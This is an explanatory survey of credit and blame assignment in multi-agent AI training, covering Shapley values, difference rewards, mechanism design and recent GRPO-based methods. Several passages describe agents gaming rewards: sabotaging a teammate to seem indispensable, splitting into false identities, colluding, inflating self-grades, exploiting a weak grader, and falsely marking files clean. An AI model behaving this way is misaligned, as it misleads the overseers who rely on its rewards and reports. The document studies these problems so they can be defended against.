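The usual remedy is to draw some orders at random, add the agents one at a time in each order, and average what each agent adds. The accuracy depends on how much an agent's contribution varies between orders, not on the number of possible groups. In the running example, A's contribution has a standard deviation of about 36, so 100 random orders would give a standard error of about 3.6. But sampling 100 orders for a team of twenty can still take up to 2,000 runs, and the same group of language-model agents may produce different results when run again.

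*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes reusing part of a recorded run when leaving out an agent. The program replays the run up to that agent's first message. A baseline, which might do nothing, then replaces the agent, and the remaining agents write new messages. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how well this works.

Yang and colleagues also claim that under the Shapley value, an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost nothing. That isn't true in the running example, where B finds the same bug as A and gets 35. Without B, A would get 75 and C would get 15. Adding B doesn't change the team's result, but it reduces A's share by 40, of which 35 goes to B and 5 to C.

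### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who worked at NASA, wanted rewards from which large numbers of agents could learn. A *difference reward* compares the team's score with the score it would have had if one agent had taken a default action:

D_i = R(a_i, a_−i) − R(c_i, a_−i)

Here a_i is agent i's action, a_−i is the other agents' actions, and c_i is the default action. If the default is to do nothing, the difference rewards in the running example equal the leave-one-out credits of 0, 0 and 30.

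Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, use the fact that such a reward always points an agent in the same direction as the team's score. The proof takes one step. Suppose agent i changes its action from a_i to b_i and the others don't change theirs. The subtracted term R(c_i, a_−i) stays the same and cancels out, so

change in D_i = R(b_i, a_−i) − R(a_i, a_−i) = change in R

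An agent that raises its own difference reward therefore raises the team's score by the same amount. Ben-Gal and Tong's baseline, which ignores the agent's own output, relies on the same cancellation.

The proof covers only one agent changing its behavior at a time. Either A or B can stop searching without any loss if the other continues, but if both stop at once, the team loses all 90. Either agent could then earn 90 by starting again, so the agents may recover as they learn. They might not recover in the earlier example of the function with a misleading name. If both leave the old name in place, neither can improve its difference reward by changing it alone, although the team would do better if both changed it.

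A difference reward is less noisy than a team reward because the subtraction removes much of the other agents' influence. In one of Wolpert and colleagues' experiments, each of 20 agents chose a bin for one item, and the team had to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with difference rewards used an average of 3.3 bins, compared with 7.8 for agents with the team reward. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, agents learned which night of the week to visit a bar. In one version of the problem, they took 1,250 simulated weeks to converge with the team reward, five times as long as with a reward of this type.

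### Choosing the default action

The default changes the size of an agent's reward but not which action is best for the agent. Suppose B and C work normally while A can search, do nothing, or send a false report that lowers the team's result by 10.

| Default for A | A searches | A does nothing | A sends a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Send a false report | 10 | 10 | 0 |

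In both rows, a false report leaves A 10 worse off than searching.

The default also affects how quickly agents learn. In another of Wolpert and colleagues' experiments, 100 agents each chose three of four music formats. Agents did much better when the default was to choose all four formats than when it was to choose none. Choosing all four is closer to choosing three, so subtracting the score under that default probably removed more noise.

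Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, also tried subtracting the team's average score over the agent's possible actions, rather than its score under one fixed default. Each agent decided whether to include one imperfect measuring device in a set, with the aim of making the devices' errors cancel out. In tests with up to 1,000 agents, the average worked better than a fixed default, while agents given the team reward struggled to learn. But the average can be hard to calculate, especially for a language-model agent with a vast number of possible messages. The agents in all these experiments were simple programs with a few options each.

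### Teaching an agent and paying its owner

A training reward only needs to show an agent which of its own actions are better, so the developer can add or subtract any amount that the agent can't affect. With the two defaults in the last table, A gets either 0 or 10 for the same search but learns the same thing. If the reward were A's pay, the choice of default would matter a great deal to A's owner.

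Someone also has to fund the payments. Suppose A, B and C belong to three companies, and a client has 90 to pay them. Under leave-one-out, the owners of A and B receive nothing. If searching costs them anything, both may withdraw, and the client gets nothing. When two agents are both indispensable, leave-one-out would cost the client 180 for a result worth 90. Shapley payments always add up to exactly what the result is worth, but Holmström's theorem then applies, so they can't give every self-interested owner a full incentive to work.

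The economist Theodore Groves studied a related problem in companies whose head office allocates resources using reports from the managers of its divisions. A manager may lie to get more resources. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, proposed that each manager receive

the division's own payoff + the head office's estimate of all the other divisions' payoffs − a constant

If the reports are honest, the estimate is the best one available. The manager's reward is then, on average, the whole company's payoff minus a constant, so a lie that hurts the company also hurts the manager. Groves points out that if rewards are just indicators of success, they don't have to add up to any set fraction of the company's payoff. Rewards in AI training are indicators of this kind. But if the managers are paid in money, then before subtracting the constants, a company with ten divisions could owe them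 about ten times what it makes.

Edward Clarke's version chooses the subtracted amounts so that nobody receives a subsidy. *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) describes it for a group deciding on a shared project. Everyone states what the project is worth to them, and the project goes ahead if these values add up to zero or more. A person pays only if their statement changes the decision, and the payment equals the net loss this causes the others.

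Suppose the owners of A, B and C are deciding whether to move their agents to a common file format, which would cost A's owner 3 and benefit the other two by 1 each. The total is −1, so they reject the move. Without A's owner, the total would have been 2 and the move would have gone ahead, so A's owner pays 2. Each owner does best by stating the move's true value to them, whatever the other two state.

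Sharing the payment equally between the owners of B and C would give them a reason to exaggerate. B's owner could claim a benefit of 1.9 instead of 1. The total would still be negative, but A's owner would now pay 2.9, and the share for B's owner would rise from 1 to 1.45. More generally, when people can value the options in any way, a mechanism that always chooses the best option and makes honesty the best policy whatever others say can't also guarantee that the payments cancel out. Green and Laffont credit proofs of this to Leonid Hurwicz, themselves and Mark Walker.

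The problem has several partial solutions. *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) covers mechanisms that return as much of the surplus as they can without giving anyone a reason to lie. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) describes two others. The group can accept a decision that isn't always the best one, or it can require only that honesty be each person's best choice on average, given what they expect from the others.

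### Making oneself indispensable

An agent can sometimes raise its measured contribution without helping the team. Suppose A locks B out of the login code. This takes time, so A's report is less thorough. The login bug is then worth only 50 to the team, and the team's total falls from 90 to 80.

What A gains depends on how the calculation treats B when A is absent:

| Rule | A works normally | A locks B out, and B stays locked out in the calculation | A locks B out, but B regains access in the calculation |
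|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 35 | 65 | 25 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 80 | −10 |

If B stays locked out when the result is calculated without A, A appears indispensable and is rewarded for the sabotage. A's difference reward can then rise even if the collective result doesn't improve, because A's own action has changed the subtracted term. The defence is to undo everything A did, including the lockout, before calculating the result without it. Yang and colleagues' replay would do this within a single job, because it removes A from its first message onwards. The replay might not help if, over many training jobs, A has kept B from learning the task.

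### Splitting into two identities

An agent might also gain credit by appearing under two names, which could happen when agents can create subagents. The effect depends on whether the agent has a rival. The table shows A's total Shapley value when it appears as one agent, as two copies that can each find the login bug, or as two halves that must work together to find it.

| | One agent | Two copies | Two halves |
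|---|---|---|---|
| B is in the team | 35 | 45 | 25 |
| B isn't in the team | 75 | 70 | 80 |

If B is there, copying helps A because one of the copies is more likely to join before B. If B isn't there, splitting into halves helps because C can add the encryption bug only after both halves have joined.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study this problem in markets for training data. In their simplest example, two providers are both needed and each receive half the value. If one splits its data between two accounts, and all three accounts are then needed, that provider's share rises to two thirds. They conclude that no rule can pay each account exactly its Shapley value and also guarantee that nobody gains by opening more accounts.

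One defence against providers that submit copies or near-copies of their data under several names is to group similar data and calculate credit for each group instead of each account. In tests on artificial data, these providers earned 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly under the ordinary Shapley value, but 0.96 times with grouping. Grouping can't detect a provider that divides its data into parts with nothing in common. Catching that requires evidence about who owns the accounts.

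Charging for each extra identity can also help. If the result in the two-provider example were worth 90, a second identity would gain its owner 15, and a third would add 7.5. With a fee of 10, the owner would still profit from adding the second identity but would lose money by adding the third. Any fee above 15 would remove the incentive to split. A developer who runs the whole team can instead count every subagent as part of the agent that created it, which is easier.

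### Several agents acting together

Groups can also manipulate the accounts. In an example from Basteck and Huettner, a company divides credit for new customers among search, display and email advertising. The managers of search and email overstate by 12 the number of customers email would have brought in without search. If they add the 12 both to email alone and to email combined with display, email gains 6 customers' worth of credit and search loses 6, so together they gain nothing. If they add it only to email alone, display appears to bring in 12 fewer customers when combined with email, so the pair gains 2 and display loses 2.

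Basteck and Huettner show that with three or more agents, the equal split is the only efficient and symmetric rule that prevents both kinds of manipulation. But agents can easily exploit it by using false names. If A appeared as two agents, it would collect 45 of the 90 instead of 30.

Clarke's payments are also open to collusion. In the vote on the file format, the owners of B and C could each claim a benefit of 3, and the project would go ahead without either of them paying anything. Green and Laffont point out that colluding is risky when the colluders don't know what others will claim. If A's owner claimed a loss of 5, the project would still go ahead, but the owners of B and C would each pay 2 for a benefit of 1.

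## Learning each agent's credit from a team reward

Difference rewards and the Shapley value both depend on the score a team would have had if one agent had been absent or had acted differently. In training, a developer usually has only the score for what the team actually did. A learning algorithm can predict the other scores from past runs, or the developer can measure them with extra runs.

### Methods from games and robotics

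Researchers who trained teams for games and simulated robots published three prediction methods in 2017 and 2018 that later work still builds on.

The first, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), trains a *critic*, a second model that predicts the team's reward from everyone's actions. Let Q(a_i, a_−i) be the critic's prediction when agent i takes action a_i and the others take a_−i. Agent i's credit is then

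A_i = Q(a_i, a_−i) − Σ_b π_i(b) · Q(b, a_−i)

where π_i(b) is the probability that agent i would have taken action b. The subtracted term is the result to expect from agent i's usual behavior, given what the others did. Suppose that A searches with probability 0.5, does nothing with probability 0.3 and sends a false report with probability 0.2, and that the critic predicts team results of 90, 90 and 80. The expected result is 88, so A gets a credit of 2 for searching and −8 for a false report.

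The critic has to learn a value for every combination of actions. Three agents with ten possible actions each have 1,000 combinations, and ten such agents have ten billion. VDN (value-decomposition networks) avoids this by writing the team's value as a sum:

Q_team = Q_A + Q_B + Q_C

Each term depends only on one agent's action and observations, so a team of three agents, each with ten actions, needs 30 values per situation instead of 1,000. Each agent can also choose its best action independently, because those choices together maximise the sum.

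QMIX keeps that advantage but replaces the sum with a more flexible function, Q_team = f(Q_A, Q_B, Q_C), which never falls when one of the three values rises. Unlike a sum, this function can represent a team in which a second report of the same bug adds nothing.

### Where the sum fails

Suppose A and B each choose one of three ways to restructure a program, and the team's reward depends on whether their choices fit together:

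| | B: option 1 | B: option 2 | B: option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: option 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| A: option 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| A: option 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best result is 8, when both agents choose option 1. But early in training, both choose at random, so option 1 gives each agent an average of (8 − 12 − 12)/3 ≈ −5.33, while options 2 and 3 each give −4. The sum that best fits the table predicts −6.22 when both agents choose option 1, and −3.56 for the four combinations that are worth 0. The agents therefore avoid option 1 and get 0.

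QMIX can't represent this table either. If B chooses option 1, A does better with option 1 than with option 2, so Q_A would have to be higher for option 1. If B chooses option 2, the reverse is true. QMIX has to approximate the table, and its agents can still end up with 0.

A perfect critic wouldn't solve the problem. When the critic's predictions are exact and both agents choose at random, COMA gives A an average credit of −0.89 for option 1 and +0.44 for each of the others, so A also learns to avoid option 1. These credits accurately reflect B's behavior, because option 1 is A's best choice only when B chooses it more than 37.5% of the time, and at random B chooses it 33.3% of the time. The renaming example has the same structure, since each agent's best action depends on a change that the other hasn't yet made. To solve this problem, the agents have to explore together, or somebody has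 to give them a plan.

### One score for a long transcript

COMA's average isn't practical for language-model agents because they have too many possible messages, and a critic for such messages is expensive to train. Many developers therefore use *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which needs no critic. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm compares their rewards. The *advantage* of attempt j, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

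A_j = (r_j − r̄) / (s + ε)

where r_j is the attempt's reward, r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a team tries the twelve-file job four times and succeeds once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from that job.

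The simplest version for teams, MAGRPO, gives an attempt's advantage to every agent that took part. GRPO also gives every token within an agent's text the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* calls this a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter runs. The shared advantage becomes less informative as the run grows. In one software-repair set-up, a single agent averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per job. If the agent makes a fatal mistake at turn 3, its later correct actions get the same penalty as the mistake.

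A team reward can also discourage helpful messages. Suppose C warns that A's plan will crash the program, A ignores the warning, and the attempt fails. Training then discourages C's warning as much as A's plan. If the reward is only pass or fail, hundreds of messages share a single score with two possible values. Many attempts can still reveal which messages help, but noise makes this slow.

Long attempts also take a lot of compute to repeat. Zhang estimates that most academic methods for training agent teams use runs of 10 to 100 steps, whereas Moonshot reports up to 1,500 for Kimi K2.5. Published results may therefore overstate how well these methods would work on the largest teams.

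Agents with different roles can also need different baselines. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2026 paper on the Dr. MAS method attributes unstable training to using one shared average as the baseline for agents whose rewards have different distributions.

### Removing an agent

One way to measure an agent's contribution is to let the team try without it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, do this with pairs of agents that solve mathematics problems. A *Thinker* writes out some reasoning, and a *Solver* reads it and gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, works like this:

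1. For each problem, the Thinker writes four pieces of reasoning, and the Solver gives an answer after reading each one.
2. The Solver also answers the problem four times without seeing any reasoning.
3. The Thinker's credit for attempt j is Δ_j = R_joint,j − R_solo,j, the score with its reasoning minus a score without it.
4. The program rescales these credits, squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1, and compares the four with each other as GRPO does.

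If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the Thinker gets 1 when the Solver succeeds only with its help, 0 when the help makes no difference, and −1 when the Solver succeeds only without it.

Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward is a mixture:

r_Solver = g · z_joint + (1 − g) · z_solo

The two z terms are the rescaled scores with and without the Thinker. The weight g is between 0 and 1 and rises when the Thinker has recently been helpful. If the Thinker has made no difference on average, g is 1/2.

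Like Ben-Gal and Tong's baseline, the solo score doesn't depend on the agent's own output, so subtracting it doesn't bias the Thinker's learning. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting it also reduces noise if the solo score is a better baseline than zero. But CCPO's random pairing can add noise compared with GRPO, which already subtracts the group's average. Suppose the four joint scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the four solo scores are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The differences are 0, 1, −1 and 0, so the Thinker gets the same credit for the first attempt, which succeeded, as for the fourth, which failed.

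The results are mixed. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, CCPO scored between 1 and 2.2 percentage points higher than a shared reward with each of four models. On AMC23, where each problem counts for 2.5 points, CCPO's score ranged from 15 points higher to 12.5 points lower. With another training algorithm and the model Olmo 3 7B, CCPO lowered the MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. Li and colleagues ran each comparison once and gave CCPO extra computation, so these figures don't show that it is reliably better.

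They also tested SEPO, a method that needs less computation, in which the two agents grade themselves and each other. An external check of the answer sets the main reward at 1 or −1, and the grades can shift an agent's reward by at most 0.2. Without this limit, agents could get more reward by grading themselves highly than by solving the problem. SEPO's results were also mixed.

### Shapley credit for a trained team

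Measuring credit by removing one agent at a time gives none to agents that can replace each other. SHARP, another 2026 method, uses Shapley values instead. Zhang presents it as a remedy for free-riding and notes that it uses a separate signal for tool calls. SHARP assumes a fixed number of agents, so it doesn't directly cover an orchestrator that creates subagents during a job.

In a team of a Thinker and a Solver, the Thinker alone is worth 0 because it gives no answer, so its Shapley value is (R_joint − R_solo)/2 and the Solver's is (R_joint + R_solo)/2. Apart from the rescaling, these values have the same form as CCPO's rewards when g is 1/2. The two approaches differ more in larger teams, because an exact Shapley calculation also needs results for all the smaller groups.

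### Rerunning from the same point

Removing an agent also changes what the others read. If B's message disappears, C may have to work from a prompt that it would never normally see. C3, the method of Chen and colleagues, avoids this by replacing the message with another that B could have written:

1. The team completes a run, and the program records everything that the agents read and wrote.
2. The program returns to the point just before B's message and has B write several alternatives from the same context.
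3. It inserts each alternative into the recorded run and lets the later agents finish, several times over. The average reward is the alternative's estimated value.
4. An alternative's credit is its estimated value minus the average for the other alternatives.

Suppose B writes three messages, and the team succeeds in 75%, 50% and 25% of their respective continuations. The first message's credit is 0.75 − (0.50 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375. The second gets 0 and the third −0.375.

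Comparing the first message with an empty one would reveal less about B's choice of words. Chen and colleagues prove that deleting a message adds the same error to every alternative at that point. More runs don't remove this error. It doesn't change the ranking of the alternatives, but it can differ between points, which makes it harder to compare agents.

C3's comparison is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results, memory contents and the choice of who acts next. It is also unbiased if the program redraws any unrecorded random events from the right distribution. The result can still be noisy when there are few continuations.

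Some state is hard to restore. If A deleted a customer's record in the first run, restoring the old messages doesn't restore the record. *From Reasoning to Agentic* proves that without such state, a log may not even show whether an action helped or harmed. For example, suppose C restarts a server exactly when it is overloaded, the log doesn't record the load, and every job succeeds. The overloaded jobs might have failed without a restart, in which case the restarts helped. Or they might have succeeded anyway, and a restart would have broken the jobs that ran without one. The log would be the same in both cases.

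Chen and colleagues tested C3 on two small models, one that plans a solution to a mathematics problem and one that writes it. They used C3 to estimate the value of each plan from four continuations, then compared the resulting ranking with one based on 16 fresh continuations. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69. This was close to the best result that could be expected, since two rankings that were each based on 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. The correlation for a critic trained on the same runs was 0.29.

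C3 also trained the pair better. Over five training runs per method, the C3 pair averaged 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for a method with a critic. On the easier GSM8K problems, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4%. These tests limited answers to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, C3 improved the untrained pair's average over four benchmarks by only 2.3 points, and the critic method improved it by 1.2. C3 needs fewer messages because it reuses the start of each run, so two plans with four solutions each require ten messages, while eight separate runs require 16.

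The method is less useful for early messages in long chains. Chen and colleagues divided the continuations for each message into two halves and measured whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages in the same order:

| Team | Rank correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| Chain of two agents | 0.64 |
| Workflow with four turns | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers and an integrator | 0.28 |
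| Chain of three agents | 0.16 |
| Chain of five agents | 0.15 |
| Chain of ten agents | 0.01 |

The variance of the noise in each credit is

σ²n / (c(n − 1))

where n is the number of alternatives, c is the number of continuations for each, and σ² is the variance of the reward once the message is fixed. This doesn't depend on the number of agents. What mostly changed was how much the first message mattered. The differences in value between alternative first messages had a variance of 0.077 in the two-agent chain and only 0.003 in the ten-agent chain. By the same formula, matching the two-agent chain's reliability in the ten-agent chain would take roughly 100 continuations per half instead of two. That expense may be pointless, because if all the first messages are about equally good, there is little for the first agent to learn.

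### Predicting the reward from past runs

C3 needs a new reward for every continuation, which is a problem if each reward requires a long test or a human judgement. *COSAC* describes a method that uses only the rewards from the original runs. It is for agents that act in a fixed order:

1. The team completes a batch of runs, and each run receives one score.
2. A regression estimates how much each agent's action adds to the score, using a sum like VDN's.
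3. For each agent, the program has the later agents continue from the action that the agent took and from alternatives. It predicts the scores with the regression, so it needs no new rewards. The agent's credit is the predicted score for its own action minus the average prediction for the alternatives.

An agent's credit includes its influence on later agents. Suppose each correct answer from A or B adds 0.2 to the team's score, and A is correct half the time. B, who reads A's answer, is correct with probability 0.9 if A is correct and 0.5 if it isn't. When A answers correctly, its direct credit is the 0.2 it adds minus the 0.1 it adds on average, or 0.1. It also raises B's chance of being correct from an average of 0.7 to 0.9, which adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A's total credit is 0.14.

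In the experiment with four agents and ten science questions, the reward varied from individual correctness (α = 1) to correct consensus (α = 0). The table shows the average reward over the whole of training, so a team that learns faster scores higher:

| Reward | MAGRPO | C3 | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus only (α = 0) | 0.663 | 0.564 | 0.721 |
| Half of each (α = 0.5) | 0.689 | 0.629 | 0.747 |
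| Individual correctness only (α = 1) | 0.738 | 0.615 | 0.757 |

COSAC's lead over MAGRPO was 0.058 with consensus alone, 0.058 with the mixed reward, and 0.019 with individual correctness alone. With individual correctness, MAGRPO had a slightly higher reward at the end of training (0.922 against 0.903). *COSAC* concludes that credit for each agent is most valuable when success depends on agreement, but the lead with the mixed reward was as large as with consensus alone, and less uncertain. The researchers had also chosen questions on which the agents initially disagreed and had room to improve.

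The evidence from programming is weaker. A planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked on ten tasks, and the reward was the share of tests that the final program passed. COSAC's reward averaged 0.948 over training and MAGRPO's averaged 0.867, but one task accounted for 81% of the difference. The two methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 paired runs.

The regression in step 2 can have the same weakness as VDN. In one test game, two agents each chose one of four numbered actions and scored +1 if both numbers were odd or both were even, and −1 otherwise. If each agent chooses at random, every action averages zero, so a sum of separate terms gives every action the same value. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced COSAC's shortfall against the best reward during training from 0.144 to 0.084. MAGRPO, which doesn't assign separate credit, had a shortfall of 0.104,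 so it did better than COSAC with a plain sum. The remedy is harder to use with many agents or actions because there are many more combinations.

Free text is also difficult because two messages are rarely identical. For the science questions, COSAC treated all messages that chose the same answer as one action. For programming, it grouped messages with similar text, so a message with a one-word bug could end up in the same group as the correct version.

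C3 came last among the methods in the table but first in Chen and colleagues' own tests. The papers used different tasks and models, and they measured resource use differently. In the simple games in *COSAC*, every method had the same number of reward evaluations, and C3 used many of its evaluations to compare alternatives, which left it with fewer updates. Chen and colleagues gave each method eight complete or partial runs per problem. A developer with cheap automatic tests has more reason to try C3 than one who pays for every reward. Each method's authors ran the tests in which it won, so an independent comparison would be more informative.

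### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot avoided estimating the subagents' credit in Kimi K2.5 by freezing them and training only the orchestrator. *Kimi K2.5* describes the subagents as copies of earlier versions of the model. During training, the orchestrator received their reports as information, much like search results. Moonshot began with small subagents to save computation and later switched to larger ones.

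The orchestrator still had to learn when delegation was worthwhile. One temporary reward, r_parallel, discourages what Moonshot calls *serial collapse* (using only one agent). The other, r_finish, discourages *spurious parallelism* (creating subagents without dividing the job sensibly). An orchestrator might still earn r_finish by handing out trivial subtasks, until the weights of both rewards fall to zero.

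Moonshot also limited how long a job could take by counting *critical steps*. At each stage t, the program adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ_t (S_main,t + max_i S_sub,i,t)

Suppose each of the twelve files takes ten steps to review and the orchestrator uses one step to delegate. One subagent reviewing all the files needs 121 critical steps. Three subagents with four files each need 41. If one of the three has ten files and the others have one each, the count is 101. Adding a fourth subagent with nothing to do doesn't reduce the count. The limit therefore favours dividing the work evenly, whatever the number of subagents.

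Moonshot reports that in broad web searches, the team was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the combined score for the accuracy and completeness of the items found rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. According to Zhang, as of May 2026 the company hadn't published the schedule for reducing the two weights, or enough about the optimiser, the training data and the effect of removing each part for others to reproduce the training. It is therefore unclear whether both temporary rewards were necessary.

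Freezing the subagents prevents them from learning from the team's failures. If C repeatedly marks files as clean without reading them, the orchestrator may learn to give C clearer instructions or check its work, but C won't improve.

### When the reward comes from a weak grader

All these methods divide the team reward, even if it is a poor measure of success. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Park, tested whether the choice of credit rule affects how much a team exploits a flawed grader.

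Three agents based on Llama 3.1 8B discussed programming tasks and submitted code. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, read the discussion and the code and gave a score between 0 and 1, which was the only source of reward. It never saw the tests that the code had to pass. A separate program ran those tests so that Park could compare the grader's score with true success. The teams differed only in their credit rule:

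- *Shared reward:* each agent received the grader's score for the team.
- *Counterfactual credit:* each agent received the team's score minus the score after the program had resampled that agent's contribution. Park calls this COMA, though it measures the second score instead of predicting it with a critic.
- *Direct grades:* the grader scored each agent's contribution separately.

Park trained five teams with each rule, and five single agents for comparison, then tested them on 50 new tasks:

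| Arrangement | True success | Grader's score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Shared reward | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Direct grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

The standard errors of the excess range from 0.02 for direct grades to 0.08 for the single agent. The standard error for counterfactual credit is 0.05, so its excess is indistinguishable from zero. With the other two team rules, the agents got higher scores from the grader but solved fewer problems.

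The grader scored failing programs too generously. Across all the tests, it gave them an average of 0.61, compared with 0.73 for working programs. It gave 0.8 to one program that counted how often one piece of text appeared in another but missed overlapping matches. Its comments on failing programs often included praise for the team's discussion and peer review.

It isn't obvious why counterfactual credit helped. It is a difference reward, so it still credits an agent for raising the grader's score, whether or not that score is accurate. If A raises the score by 0.2 with a persuasive but false claim, A's credit also rises by 0.2. Counterfactual credit may have changed how quickly the agents learned to exploit the grader without removing their incentive to do so.

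Park says the program trained each agent on the run's GRPO advantage multiplied by that agent's credit. If an agent made a below-average run worse, both numbers would be negative and their product positive, so training would encourage the harmful contribution. Either the description leaves out a step, or the experiment tested something other than ordinary counterfactual credit.

This was a one-person course project without peer review. It used a single pair of small models, one kind of task and five training runs per rule. The project also tested whether agents behaved differently when told that their chat was private. That finding looked clear halfway through training but disappeared with longer training and more runs. The result for credit rules needs a larger replication before a developer relies on it. Until then, a developer can run real tests on some of the jobs and keep the results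 out of the reward, as Park did, which would reveal a growing gap under any credit rule.

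## Finding which agent caused a failure

When a user finds a serious bug in file nine a month after the review, the developer needs to find out which agent went wrong, not divide a reward. Reversing the sign of a credit rule to assign blame is a poor way to do this. Suppose C marked file nine as clean without opening it. A difference reward with doing nothing as the default compares the outcome with what would have happened if C had done nothing. Nobody would have read the file in that case either, so C's share of the blame is zero. To detect an omission, the developer has to compare what C did with what C should have done, which requires knowing C's job.

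A failure can also have several causes that are each sufficient. If A and B each add a fault that crashes the program, it will still crash when only one fault is removed, so a test that removes one fault at a time identifies neither agent as a cause. Blame also depends on what an agent knew. If the orchestrator told C that B had already read file nine, C had a good reason to skip it.

### Degrees of responsibility

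Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper from 2004, deal with multiple causes by counting the other changes needed before an agent's act becomes decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of such changes. If the act isn't a cause of the outcome at all, the degree is 0.

Their main example is a vote among eleven people. If the result is 11–0, changing any single vote would not change the outcome. But if five of the other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each majority voter is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

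In the crash with two faults, each fault becomes decisive only if the other is removed, so A and B each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Suppose instead that C skips file nine and B, whose job is to check C's reviews, skips the check. Either could have caught the bug alone, so each has a degree of 1. Unlike Shapley values, these degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total. That suits blame, because B's failure to check doesn't make C's failure any smaller.

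The order of events can matter too. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. In a model that records only the two throws, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. In a model that also records which rock hit the bottle, Billy's is 0, although he did the same thing as Suzy and a court would probably hold him partly responsible. If A and B both send a command to delete a database, their degrees of responsibility could likewise depend on whether the log records exact times.

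The measure is also crude because it gives a degree of 1 both to a voter who decides a 1–0 vote and to one who decides a 100–99 vote, even though the second shares the decision with 99 others. Halpern was already working on a version that used the Shapley value to distinguish such cases, and *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work that uses this value to distribute blame.

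Chockler and Halpern also suggest weighting contributions by size. In their example, a porch that can bear 999 pounds collapses under two people's loads of rubbish, which weigh 900 and 100 pounds. They give each person a degree of 1/2, but this seems to be a slip, because removing either load would have saved the porch and both degrees should be 1. The weights matter if the porch can bear only 99 pounds, because either load alone would break it. The degrees are then 1/2 each without weights, and 0.9 and 0.1 with them.

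### Blame and belief

Chockler and Halpern use "responsibility" for what an agent's act caused and "blame" for what the agent could have expected it to cause. The degree of blame is an average over the situations that the agent thought possible before it acted:

blame = Σ_s P(s) · r(s)

where P(s) is the probability that the agent gave to situation s, and r(s) is its degree of responsibility in that situation. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The person with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

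A court might judge a person's blame by what they believed when they acted, what they should have believed, or what they believed after the event. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used all three. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure is not to blame if judged by his own beliefs, but a lawyer could argue that he should have known about the danger and measured the patient's blood pressure.

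The choice could make a tenfold difference for C. Suppose C thought that file nine had a 20% chance of containing a serious bug and that B had a 50% chance of reading the file and catching the bug. But C's instructions made clear that nobody else would read the file.

| Beliefs used | Chance of a bug | Chance that nobody else catches it | C's blame for skipping the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| What C believed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
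| What C should have believed | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| What C knows after the user finds the bug | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A language model's beliefs are hard to measure, so a developer would probably have to rely on the second row and ask what the text in C's context window should have led C to expect. Chockler and Halpern's definitions also leave out an agent's intentions and alternatives, so they don't settle whether what it did was morally wrong.

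### Outcomes that several agents, or none, could have prevented

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses a stricter test. An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. Naumov and Tao call this diffusion of responsibility, by which they mean a feature of the decision procedure, not the psychological tendency to leave work to others.

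They prove that a procedure for two agents can avoid such overlaps only if one of them is a "dictator", able to impose any outcome whatever the other does. With more agents, the procedure must be an "elected dictatorship", in which every possible course of events gives some agent that power at some point. The proof covers only agents that act in turn and can see all earlier actions. An elected dictatorship also doesn't guarantee that just one agent is responsible. The US procedure is an elected dictatorship, since Congress can force either result, but it still allows the overlap.

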